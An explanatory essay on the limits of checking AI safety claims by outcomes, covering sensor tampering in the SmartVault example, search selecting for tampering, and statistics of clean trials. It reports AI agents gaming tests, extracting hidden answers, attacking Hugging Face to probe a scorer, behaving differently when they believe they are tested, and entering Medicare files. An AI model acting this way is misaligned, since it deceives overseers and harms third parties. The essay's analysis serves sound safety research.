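# Why an AI's claims about a plan's safety and long-run effects cannot be checked by outcomes before acting

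## What it takes to check an AI's claim against what happens

People can check many of an AI's claims by acting on them and looking at the result. They can run the code, play the move or make the compound without understanding how the AI arrived at its answer. But this method tends to fail for claims that a plan is safe and claims about its long-run effects, both of which matter a good deal in AI safety.

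Suppose an AI tells a programmer that "this patch makes the failing test pass", and tells an electricity company that "this plan for running the power grid has no hidden side effects". The programmer can check the first claim within a minute by applying the patch and running the test. The company can try its plan too, and a disaster would refute the second claim. But a month in which the lights stay on would fall well short of confirming it, because the company would see the same thing if the plan were ageing the transformers at twice the normal rate, or leaving the network unable to restart after a blackout, and nobody was measuring either.

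### Three conditions

An outcome check tests an AI's claim by acting on it, or by letting events run, and then comparing the result with the claim. It needs three things. This list comes from asking what can go wrong between trying a claim and learning from the trial, and is not a standard one from the literature.

1. The observation must differ according to whether the claim is true.
2. The observation must arrive before the decision that rests on the claim.
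3. A wrong claim must be affordable, meaning that people can undo or make good the harm of having acted on it.

Bayes' rule gives the first condition an exact form. The odds on a claim after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio

P(observation, if the claim is true) / P(observation, if the claim is false).

Suppose the programmer starts out 80% confident that the patch works, which is odds of 4 to 1. A good patch almost always passes the test, and a bad one passes by luck one time in fifty. A pass is therefore about 50 times as likely if the patch is good, and it raises the odds to 200 to 1. Now suppose the company is also 80% confident in its plan, but a plan with a hidden side effect would still produce a quiet month nine times in ten. A quiet month is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the plan is safe, and it raises the company's confidence to about 82%.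 If a quiet month were equally likely either way, the company would learn nothing from it, however carefully it watched.

The second condition is more about the order of events than speed. A result that takes a year is early enough for a decision that can wait two. In practice, meeting this condition requires a trial that is smaller than the decision or comes before it, as when the programmer runs the patch on a copy of the software before shipping it to customers. The company might try its plan in one district for a week. The trial helps to the extent that a district in a mild week behaves like the whole network in a hard winter, which it will not for some effects.

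Third, checking a claim by its outcome means acting on it, so if the claim is false, the resulting harm is part of the check. Eating a mushroom to test the claim that it is safe gives a clear result before anyone else has to decide whether to eat one, but it is a bad test because it poisons the tester if the claim is false.

| Claim | Does the observation differ? | Does it come before the decision? | Is a wrong claim affordable? |
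|---|---|---|---|
| "This chess move is the best one here" | Yes, over many games; one game is weak evidence | Yes, in practice games | Yes, at the price of a lost game |
| "This protein folds into this shape" | Yes, a laboratory can determine the structure | Yes, if the experiment precedes the costly use | Usually, at the price of laboratory time |
| "This patch fixes the bug" | Yes for faults the tests cover | Yes, on a copy | Usually; not in a pacemaker |
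| "The sensors were not tampered with" | No, if the tampering makes the readings look normal | The readings come early but carry no news | Depends on what the sensors guard |
| "This policy does no harm over thirty years" | Partly; other causes blur the result | No | Often not |

Several of the entries depend on how someone intends to use the claim. An error in a predicted protein structure matters little when the prediction only suggests the next experiment, but it is expensive when a company has skipped the experiment and built a drug programme on the prediction. The conditions therefore apply to a claim together with a decision, and the same claim may be checkable for one decision but not for another.

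The protein row also shows that checking a claim against outcomes requires little understanding of the AI that made it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks that predict how biological systems behave. People might then understand nothing about those networks except that they predict well. That would be enough for people to rely on a claim that meets all three conditions.

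### A forecast is not yet an outcome

An obvious way around the second and third conditions is to ask the AI, before acting, what would happen. A predictor is a trained model that forecasts what sensors will show if someone takes a given sequence of actions. Christiano and colleagues build their report around one, in an imagined vault where an AI guards a diamond. It takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. A search procedure goes through many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

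An AI's forecast of a plan's results is available before anyone acts, and predicting a bad result harms no one. But people who use the forecast to judge the plan are checking one of the AI's outputs against another, not against what happens, so the forecast needs checking as much as the plan does.

Predictors of this type already exist in robotics. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a video generator retrained to predict what a robot's four cameras would record, given an image of a scene and a sequence of robot poses. The team used it to forecast how well eight versions of a control policy (the model that steers the robot) would do at five tabletop tasks, and compared the forecasts with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately. When the team added toys,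 coloured cloths and unfamiliar objects, the predicted and real success rates of the strongest policy across these changes still correlated at 0.86.

The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones throughout. This hardly matters to an engineer choosing between two policies, who mainly needs the ranking to be correct. But a correct ranking is not enough to tell whether a robot will drop a knife less than once in ten thousand attempts.

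Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report an even closer match, a correlation of 0.989 between evaluations in their video simulator and evaluations on real robots. This is very strong evidence for predicted outcomes, but establishing it required real trials, and it covers only the policies tested in them. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), notes more generally that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a controller that reaches new situations or exploits an artifact of the simulation.

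Searching for the best forecast makes this worse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes how an agent trained to maximise reward inside an imperfect model may find behaviour that does well in simulation and poorly in reality. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), planning tends to favour courses of action for which the model's forecasts are most optimistic and least supported by evidence. This can happen without any ill intent. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good, and the forecast of each one's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the best forecast will look, on average, about 3.2 points better than it is, because the search selects the plan whose value is most overestimated.

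Roboticists can check a forecast by running the winning policy on the hardware. The forecast narrows the choice of policies, and the hardware run shows how the chosen one performs. But safety tests on hardware are often infeasible, because staging a scene with broken glass or a hot stove can endanger the robot and the people near it. This is partly why the Gemini Robotics Team turned to simulation for safety testing. The simulator revealed unsafe behaviours, and the team confirmed some of them by reproducing them on real robots. When the robot handled a hazardous scene well in simulation and nobody staged that scene, the forecast is the only evidence that the robot would handle it well in reality.

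Even a perfect predictor would not change whether the first condition is met, because a flawless forecast of the sensor readings is only as informative as the readings themselves. If the readings would look the same whether or not the plan is doing damage, the forecast will too.

The company, then, wants to know a latent fact about its grid, meaning one it cannot observe directly. The predictor may still have inferred this fact while making its forecast. Christiano and colleagues say that such a model "knows" the fact. They don't define this formally, but one sign they look for is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and helps the model predict well. A readout is a report of what a model represents as true, which people get either from its internal state or from answers they have trained to reflect that state. If the company had a readout it could trust, it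 could ask about the transformers directly, though it would take a longer argument to settle whether it needs one.

### Knowledge to try out and knowledge to rely on

The idea of looking inside a model for what it has learned is older than that report, and its original purpose was broader. Chris Olah, who then led the interpretability team at OpenAI, proposed using machine learning as a microscope, and Evan Hubinger described the proposal in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. People would train a model to predict a body of data, study its internals to find out what it had learned, and act on the findings themselves, instead of building an AI that acts in the world. Hubinger's example is Google Translate. Ordinary users get translations from it, whereas a microscope would give them the knowledge of language that the system must contain to translate. Olah commented under the post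 that the account was pretty accurate and credited the name "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata.

How much anyone has to trust a tool for inspecting an AI's internals depends on what they do with its findings. The best-documented case involves AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess far better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program's internal activations for patterns that distinguish the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than they fitted human games. Then they gave puzzles built on these patterns to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's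 solutions and 24 of 51 new ones afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and allow that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, because an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's own move. These limits matter little, because a grandmaster who doubts one of the ideas can play it and drop it if it loses. This is partly why Schut and colleagues chose chess, where it is easier to establish whether an idea is useful than in science or medicine.

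Other findings of this kind can be checked in a similar way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists several, including previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell expresses. A biologist can test such a feature in the lab. A method of finding these features that produced nine false leads for every true one might still be useful, as long as the false leads were easy to rule out.

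If the company uses the same instrument to look for hidden side effects in the grid plan and the reading is "none", it has no game or experiment to test that reading against. It consulted the model's internals because trying the plan would not settle the question, so an error in the reading would carry into the decision uncorrected.

Microscope AI, as Hubinger describes it in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), uses tools for inspecting a model for two purposes. People study the model to learn about the data, and they can test much of what they learn. During training, they also use the tools to judge the model's safety, by verifying that it is only predicting and has not begun to optimise for anything, which could make it deceptive. Hubinger leaves open whether one can separate predicting from optimising at all, let alone with the tools available.

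Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act, and the record in go gave little reason for optimism. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, wrote that players had learned a good deal from the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning, but he knew of no new go knowledge that had come from studying their internals. In the overview, Hubinger sees the best prospects for microscopes in high-level decisions, such as running a company, where the choices are few and a person can easily make each one. Such decisions are hard to check by their outcomes because, when someone makes only a few large choices, a single wrong one can do serious harm and there may be no second attempt in which to apply what was learned.

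## Sensors that read the same whether or not the claim is true

An outcome check fails its first condition when people would observe the same thing whether the claim is true or false. This can happen by chance, as when an electricity company has no instrument on the part that is wearing out. It becomes much more likely when a computer searches for plans whose results will look good, because a plan can look good either by doing the job or by interfering with whatever people use to check it. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with their vault story.

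### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (motors, locks and other devices that can act on the room). The owner can watch the room through a camera, but she cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so she has an AI operate them for her.

1. The predictor forecasts the camera's footage for a possible sequence of actions.
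2. People watch some of these forecast videos and judge whether each one shows a good result. They can follow a few of the action sequences themselves, but many are far too complicated, so they have to go by the video.
3. Developers train a further model to predict those judgements, which lets the system rate many more videos than anyone could watch.
4. The search picks the sequence whose video rates best, and the vault carries it out.

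Suppose the predictor and the search are both very good, and a thief is on the way. One sequence of actions keeps the thief out. Another lets him leave with the diamond and puts a glass copy on the pedestal. A third lets him take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. People rate each sequence only by its forecast video, and all three videos show a diamond on a pedestal, so the ratings are equal. The search compares only those ratings, so it has no basis for choosing the first sequence over the others. This can happen even if nobody built the AI to deceive.

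Leaving a copy or a picture is an example of sensor tampering, which is any action that makes measurements look good without the measured thing being good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) calls this measurement tampering. The worry predates the SmartVault. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a small simulated world of rocks and diamonds in which an agent can visit some tiles to add fake diamonds to its own view and collect extra reward for them.

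In all three cases the predictor's forecast is correct. To forecast a clear view of a diamond after the thief has taken it, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the copy or the picture. Getting a model to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The main difficulty is training a reporter that answers from the model's own representation of the world (a direct translator) instead of answering as a person who had watched the same video would (a human simulator).

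### What the footage is worth

Let H be the hypothesis that the plan keeps the diamond safe, and T the hypothesis that the plan loses the diamond and makes the footage look normal. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of H against T by the likelihood ratio, P(footage | H) / P(footage | T). If the footage is equally probable under H and T, the ratio is 1 and watching the footage does not change the odds.

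The same is true of anything that people or machines compute from the footage. If every possible recording is as probable under T as under H, then so is every feature of the recording, and neither slow playback nor better image analysis will distinguish T from H. Careful viewing helps only when the recordings differ in ways that careless viewers miss.

Evidence supports a claim only relative to a particular alternative. Footage of a diamond is excellent evidence against an ordinary theft, which would leave an empty pedestal. Suppose the owner starts out 80% confident that the plan is safe, and gives 15% to an ordinary theft and 5% to a theft with tampering. Seeing the diamond on the video rules out the ordinary theft and raises her confidence in the plan to 94% (80 parts out of 85). The remaining 6% is the chance of a theft with tampering, and if the tampering lasts, another month of the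 same footage won't change that figure.

Agreement between sensors is not evidence for a claim if they would agree whether or not the claim were true. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a simple test world, a grid with a robot, some rocks, and a diamond on a plate that reports the weight of whatever is on it. Two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot can trap the robber, or it can arrange for diamond-coloured objects to be in front of the cameras and something of the right weight to be on the plate. If it makes the substitution without a gap, three sensors of two different types give the readings expected from a diamond at every step in both cases. The readings would expose a clumsy theft, but they can't show whether the robot trapped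 the robber or staged the scene.

### Searching for good footage

The owner's 5% estimate for tampering might be reasonable for a plan someone chose without regard to the footage, but it could be far too low for one that a search picked because its footage looks good.

Suppose, for illustration, that 110 plans have a predicted video showing the diamond, and that 10 of them protect the diamond while 100 tamper with the camera. If the search returns one of these plans at random, the chance that it tampers is 100 in 110, or about 91%. Watching the video again does not help, since all 110 videos show the diamond.

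Now the owner adds a sensor that exposes 50 of the 100 tampering plans. The other 50 remain alongside 10 honest ones, so the chance of a bad plan is 50 in 60, or 83%, and the owner is only slightly safer. If each further sensor exposed half of the tampering plans that the earlier ones had missed, it would take seven sensors in all to bring that chance below 10%. But further sensors might not lower it at all. If the surviving 50 plans all use a copy that looks and weighs the same as the diamond, adding more cameras and scales will leave the chance at 83%.

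The same sensor is more useful when tampering is rare. With 100 honest plans and 10 tampering ones, a sensor that exposes half the tampering plans lowers the chance that a good-looking plan is bad from 9% to about 5%. A sensor's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how many of the good-looking plans are honest, which nobody can determine from the sensors.

A stronger search can make that proportion worse. Suppose that fooling the camera takes many coordinated steps, and that a weak search, which tries only short sequences, finds 8 honest plans and no tampering plans. A stronger search also tries long sequences and finds the other 2 honest plans and all 100 tampering plans. The share of tampering plans among those found rises from zero to 91%.

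Picking a plan at random probably understates the danger, because a search normally returns the plan with the highest score. A plan that really guards the diamond can still fail to stop the thief, so its footage might look good 99% of the time. A picture placed in front of the lens looks the same whatever the thief does, so its footage might look good 99.9% of the time. A search thorough enough to find both kinds of plan will always choose the picture, even if plans that really guard the diamond are a thousand times more common.

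*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) sets out a general version of the problem. An evaluator sees only part of what an agent did and scores the agent on that part. Let J be the average score the agent would earn if the evaluator saw everything, and J_obs the average score it earns from what the evaluator does see. The evaluation error is then

Δ = J_obs − J.

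Rearranging gives J_obs = J + Δ. One more point of error raises the observed score as much as one more point of real quality, so a search that maximises that score will increase whichever is easier to increase.

Better search need not lead to tampering, because the long sequences might contain mostly clever ways of guarding the diamond. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the danger arises if tampering with the sensors is easier than achieving the goal. Whether it is easier will vary from one job to another.

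The same post gives an example from arithmetic where one can count the cases exactly. Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime takes a smaller number a, raises it to the power n, divides by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. Below a million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who picks a number at random and sees it pass for every a can be more than 99.9% sure that it is prime. The test becomes less reliable if he searches for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among composites. In the extreme case, he looks for a multiple of 7 larger than 7, which no prime can be. The first such number to pass for every a is 1,729, a Carmichael number, and all later ones are Carmichael numbers too, so the same test is now wrong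 every time a number passes.

### More sensors, and hidden ones

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more sensors and have them watch one another, but they don't want to rely on this. It may fail against a sophisticated enough system, and they want a method that would work even in the worst case. They also think it is dangerous and unstable for an owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

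The worst-case reason will do little to persuade an engineer who has to protect a real vault next year and would be glad of something that usually works. The worry about instability is harder to dismiss, because the search is still looking for plans that fool the sensors, and every improvement in the search tests them again. On this view, human inspectors are sensors too. Christiano and colleagues are most concerned about a case in which the AI incapacitates the inspectors and writes their report for them. In a less extreme case, an inspector might look at the glass copy and not notice that it is fake.

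The Alignment Research Center also gives an argument for more sensors. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeded and left no trace. And people would not need proof of tampering, because they could reject any plan that produced something odd and avoidable. This standard would also reject good plans, but that loss may be acceptable. In the example with 110 plans, a rule that rejected 8 of the 10 honest plans and 99 of the 100 tampering ones would lower the chance of a bad plan from 91% to 33%.

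A cleverer proposal is to install a hidden sensor and leave its readings out of the score that the search maximises. Fooling this sensor does not raise a plan's score, so if it takes any extra effort, the search will not select a plan that does it. If a plan put a picture in front of the visible camera, a hidden camera in another corner would show it.

However, a plan can accidentally make a hidden sensor give a false reading. The glass copy looks real on the hidden camera just as it does on the visible one. Adding visible cameras makes this more likely, because making one copy may be easier than putting a picture in front of each of twenty lenses. A hidden scale would work better than a hidden camera, since a copy made for the cameras need not have the right weight. The AI may also work out from its view of the room, or from the owner's past habits, that the hidden sensor exists. This matters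 if the hidden readings indirectly affect the AI's training, for example because people consult them when they label examples.

Hidden sensors also lose value with use. Suppose one detects half of the tampering, and the engineers draw plans at random, discarding each one in which the sensor detects tampering, until one passes. That plan has an 83% chance of being bad, however many they discarded before it. If they also adjust the AI after each failure until it stops failing, they are selecting for good readings on the hidden sensor, and the chance may be higher than 83%. An alarm from a hidden sensor is therefore better treated as a reason to rethink the design than as one more thing to fix.

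A hidden sensor gives its real readings only after the vault has acted. To use the sensor beforehand, someone has to train a predictor on its readings to forecast them, and keep those forecasts out of the search.

Software provides a fair test of the idea because developers can hold back some of their tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately, but not the hidden tests, which combined the same features as a real user would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs.

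Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between each program's visible and hidden pass rates. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably close the gap and often widened it among the worst runs. Stronger models had smaller gaps than weaker ones, which counts against a simple rule that more capable systems game their tests more.

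The study counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the test or reward instead of doing the task. That seems too broad. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, and an honest programmer can produce the same result by making mistakes. The distinction matters for judging the agent, but much less for a developer who had only the visible tests, because she could learn very little from a perfect score in either case. The hidden tests could expose the failures because the researchers knew what a finished program should do and could run it without risk.

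### Hardened sensors and new experiments

Engineers could instead try to make sensors that are extremely hard to fool. For instance, they could put a tag holding a secret key inside the diamond. A laser would send the tag a new challenge many times a second, and the tag would have to return the right answer before the next frame of video. A picture of the diamond could not answer these challenges. To fool the check, the AI would have to extract the key, move the tag, or reroute its signals within a fraction of a second.

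This protects the path between the tag and the camera very well. The weak point is the link between the tag and the diamond, because the check establishes only that the tag is in the room. If someone can remove the tag from the stone without setting off its defences, it will keep producing correct responses from an otherwise empty pedestal. Most of what people want to protect also has nowhere to put a tag. For example, it is hard to say where one would attach a tag to certify that a power grid will restart after a blackout.

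The Alignment Research Center takes hardening sensors seriously, partly because people could use other AI systems to find the weak points first, but it has several worries, including how a sensor reading is defined. If a reading is whatever number ends up in a file in a data centre, anyone who gains control of the data centre can write any reading they like, even if the sensor in the vault is hardened. A predictor trained on that file would correctly forecast the false numbers.

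Another worry is that hardening may work for a long time and then fail abruptly. As long as fooling the sensors is harder than guarding the diamond, the search returns plans that protect the diamond, and the vault builds up a good record. But each improvement in the search brings tampering closer to being the easier option. Once it is easier, the search starts returning plans that tamper instead. The readings stay as good as ever, and the earlier record gives no warning of the change. The Center also finds it frightening to depend on a world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could and only the balance of physical power prevents them.

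The Center sketches a less demanding version, in which engineers make the sensors hard enough to fool that no plan will do so by accident. A plan that fooled them would then have to come from a system that was in some sense trying to, and engineers could look inside the system for signs of that aim. The Center regards finding those signs as the main obstacle, because a system might propose successful plans without representing the difference between tampering and doing the job.

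The owner could also ask a second AI to design an experiment that would expose any deception, such as building an X-ray machine to examine the pedestal. This is a good idea if she understands the experiment and can run it with equipment the plan hasn't touched. If she doesn't understand it, running it may itself tamper with the evidence. An AI rewarded for finding signs of fraud could walk her through steps that produce those signs even if there was no fraud.

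The owner could judge each vault by how short an experiment makes it look suspicious, but this works only if real tampering takes less work to expose than false evidence takes to create. Suppose it takes 100 steps to plant false evidence in an untouched vault. Careless tampering that takes 10 steps to uncover will stand out. But thorough tampering might take 200 steps to uncover, while planting false evidence would still take about 100. The shortest experiments that make this vault look suspicious would then be those that plant false evidence, which would make any vault look suspicious, so the measure could not distinguish this vault from an untouched one.

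### Detectable in principle

Some people doubt that any tampering could escape every possible experiment. They argue that a world where the diamond is gone must differ from one where it is still there, and that a real difference should show up in some possible observation.

For most of the cases that matter this is right, and the argument about the SmartVault can grant it. Anyone who walks into the room will find the picture, and a jeweller can tell glass from diamond. What the argument needs is only that the sensors in place, at the time of the decision, would read the same either way. People who ask whether some tampering is detectable may have any of these questions in mind:

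- Is there any measurement, now or later, that would come out differently?
- Do the sensors that the owner has installed come out differently?
- Does she learn this before she has to act?

For the glass copy, the answer to the first question is yes, but the answers to the other two may both be no. The Alignment Research Center describes a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. A faster camera would catch him, but that does not help an owner who has only the slower one. Fermat's test had the same limitation. Mathematicians had no fast test that could tell Carmichael numbers from primes until the 1970s, although such tests had always been possible.

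A few cases may be undetectable even in principle, or nearly so. If a thief left an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond, no examination of the stone could reveal the exchange. Christiano and colleagues mention a plan that replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, and set it aside as a marginal example of robbery. That seems reasonable, because the closer the replica is to perfect, the less clear it is that the owner has lost anything she cares about. The researchers concentrate on facts that people would readily understand if told, such as that the diamond is no longer in the room.

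Extra sensors help most when the plan's actions cannot easily reach them and they measure something that easy ways of cheating fail to fake, as a scale does when a copy is too light. They help more when the task is easy to do honestly, because then only a small share of the plans that look good involve tampering. They also need to detect a problem while someone can still stop the plan. Otherwise, the forecast of their readings has to be accurate enough to use instead.

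### What current systems do with their tests

The diamond story is hypothetical, but developers do train and select AI agents by automatic scores, and the agents sometimes earn those scores dishonestly. Several groups have measured the share of good-looking results that are bad, which was 91% in the example with 110 plans.

*Countdown-Code* reports what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were confirmed to be cheating. In a trial on realistic coding tasks, the highest share was 41%, for a small model that had been rewarded in training for passing tests. The *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found that the agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours.

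These shares depend on how hard it is to do the task honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating in 57% of the judgements on agents' final solutions, with rates for individual models between 21% and 76%. The agents took the shortcut more often when it remained the easiest way to get a high score, and adding a rule to the prompt lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, these rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. But it used a fixed set of problems, so it could not rule out that the more capable models cheat on harder problems instead.

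Cheating has already made one important measurement hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

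METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, its standard practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

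METR could not have determined from passing scores alone which successes were real. It found the cheating by looking for it, so its additional checks helped a good deal. But the 11.3-hour estimate still assumes that METR caught the cheating that mattered, and METR would have counted any cheating it missed as honest success.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents may try to learn how a sensor works. OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to do this mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. No honest plan could pass those tasks, so any plan that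 earned a good score would have had to fool the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts, and they looked mostly at a single week of events. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. A motive inferred from an agent's written reasoning is also less certain than a record of what it did. Still, an agent trying only to copy the answers would have had little use for the details of the scorer, which are useful for finding out what the scorer would fail to detect.

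METR wrote in its June report that it was somewhat reassured by how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults. Evaluators would see the same clean record from a model that had stopped misbehaving as from one that had learned to hide it. METR thinks the usual pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish the two, because doing so would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

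## Why the absence of side effects is harder to confirm than success

Even if every sensor on the electricity company's grid is accurate, the company will find it harder to confirm that its plan did no harm than to confirm that it worked.

A power company can check whether a plan reached its goal because the goal specifies what to measure. If the goal was to cut fuel costs by 5% without losing power anywhere, the fuel bills and the outage log will settle the matter. The claim that the plan has no harmful side effects is harder to confirm because it covers every possible harm, and nobody has a complete list. The plan might age the transformers, overload lines in a neighbouring country, or warm a river enough to kill the fish. Any one of these would refute the claim, but confirming it would require ruling out every harm, including the ones nobody has thought of. No finite set of observations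 can do that, even if the sensors are accurate.

The absence of side effects is hard to confirm because the list of possible side effects is open-ended. Even a sweeping negative claim can be checked when the list is finite. For example, a computer can confirm that a program changed no files outside its own folder by comparing every file before and after the run. Some goals are open-ended too, and confirming that a plan makes the grid "resilient" is about as hard as confirming that it does no harm.

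When researchers train agents to avoid side effects, it is impractical to write down a penalty for every bad one, because each action can have many effects. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes how hard it is to define a measure of side effects that works across many settings. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) relates the problem of avoiding side effects to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged.

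### What a run of clean trials establishes

The company could instead try the plan many times and count the failures. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown chance p of a failure, that the trials are independent, and that someone notices each failure. The probability that n trials all come out clean is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

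(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm (ln) of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, using the plan 10,000 times would cause ten failures on average. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound after n trials rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

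The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the trials do little to distinguish zero from a small number. A plan that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. By Bayes' rule, seeing no failures in those trials multiplies the odds that a plan never fails, rather than failing at that rate, by only 1.35.

Three million trials may be practical for software that runs in seconds, but each of the electricity company's trials takes a month. Three years without a side effect would put an upper bound of about 8% on the monthly risk, and lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 such months, or 250 years. The company's engineers may judge from their knowledge of grids that the real risk is far below 8%. They may well be right, but their confidence would then come almost entirely from that knowledge, not from the trials.

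The bound also depends on someone noticing each failure. If the testers notice only a fraction d of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(nd). With d at 10%, the same 3,000 clean trials rule out only failure rates above 1%. For a kind of harm that nobody is looking for, d is zero, and no number of clean trials gives a bound.

### When the trials do not resemble the use

Even if observers catch every failure, the 3/n limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure holds only under the conditions of those trials, and a new plan will meet other conditions. Suppose that 1% of its future uses fall in circumstances that never came up in testing, such as a severe ice storm, and that in the worst case it fails every time there. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the overall failure rate could still be about 1.1%, and more trials in ordinary weather cannot bring this worst-case rate below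 1%. The less a plan resembles earlier ones, the less anyone knows about the size of that untested share.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety when a system has used it to choose the plan from many candidates. Suppose a computer runs 3,000 trials on each of 1,000 plans, all of which fail once in 500 uses, and picks one with no recorded failures. About two or three plans will have a clean record by luck, and the chance that at least one does is better than 90%. The rule of three then puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the chosen plan's failure rate, which is half the real rate. Fresh trials of that plan would almost certainly reveal the error, so it is easy to correct wherever trials are easy to run.

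Fresh trials help less when a plan comes from a search that ignores some of its harms. A search for the cheapest way to run a power grid tends to exploit whatever the cost figure leaves out. If running transformers hot saves fuel and the cost figure omits the wear, the search will produce a plan that runs them hot. Tests of a thousand ordinary plans would reveal little about this one, and even fresh trials would show no problem if nobody measured the wear.

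The system may also behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although they had a live connection and reached some real systems. Early in its run, one model, Claude Mythos 5, reasoned that its next step would not be acceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' calendar showed 2026. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

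The models in these three incidents may have behaved worse than they would have in ordinary use, because they thought nothing was at stake. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would instead look safer in trials than it is in use. However many trials are run without a failure, they bound the failure rate only for a system with the same beliefs it had during the trials. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence about whether models usually behave better or worse in tests than in ordinary use.

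### Side effects that surfaced months later

Developers usually have an agent's score as soon as a run ends, but they can take much longer to discover its side effects. In 2026, several AI developers learned that their agents had entered other people's systems weeks or months earlier.

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research government spending on medicines got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was not looking for such cases until its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which led it to review earlier runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the review covered "billions" of runs and that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible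 for the portal, on September 10, twelve weeks after the incident, and the agency's staff noticed the email the next day.

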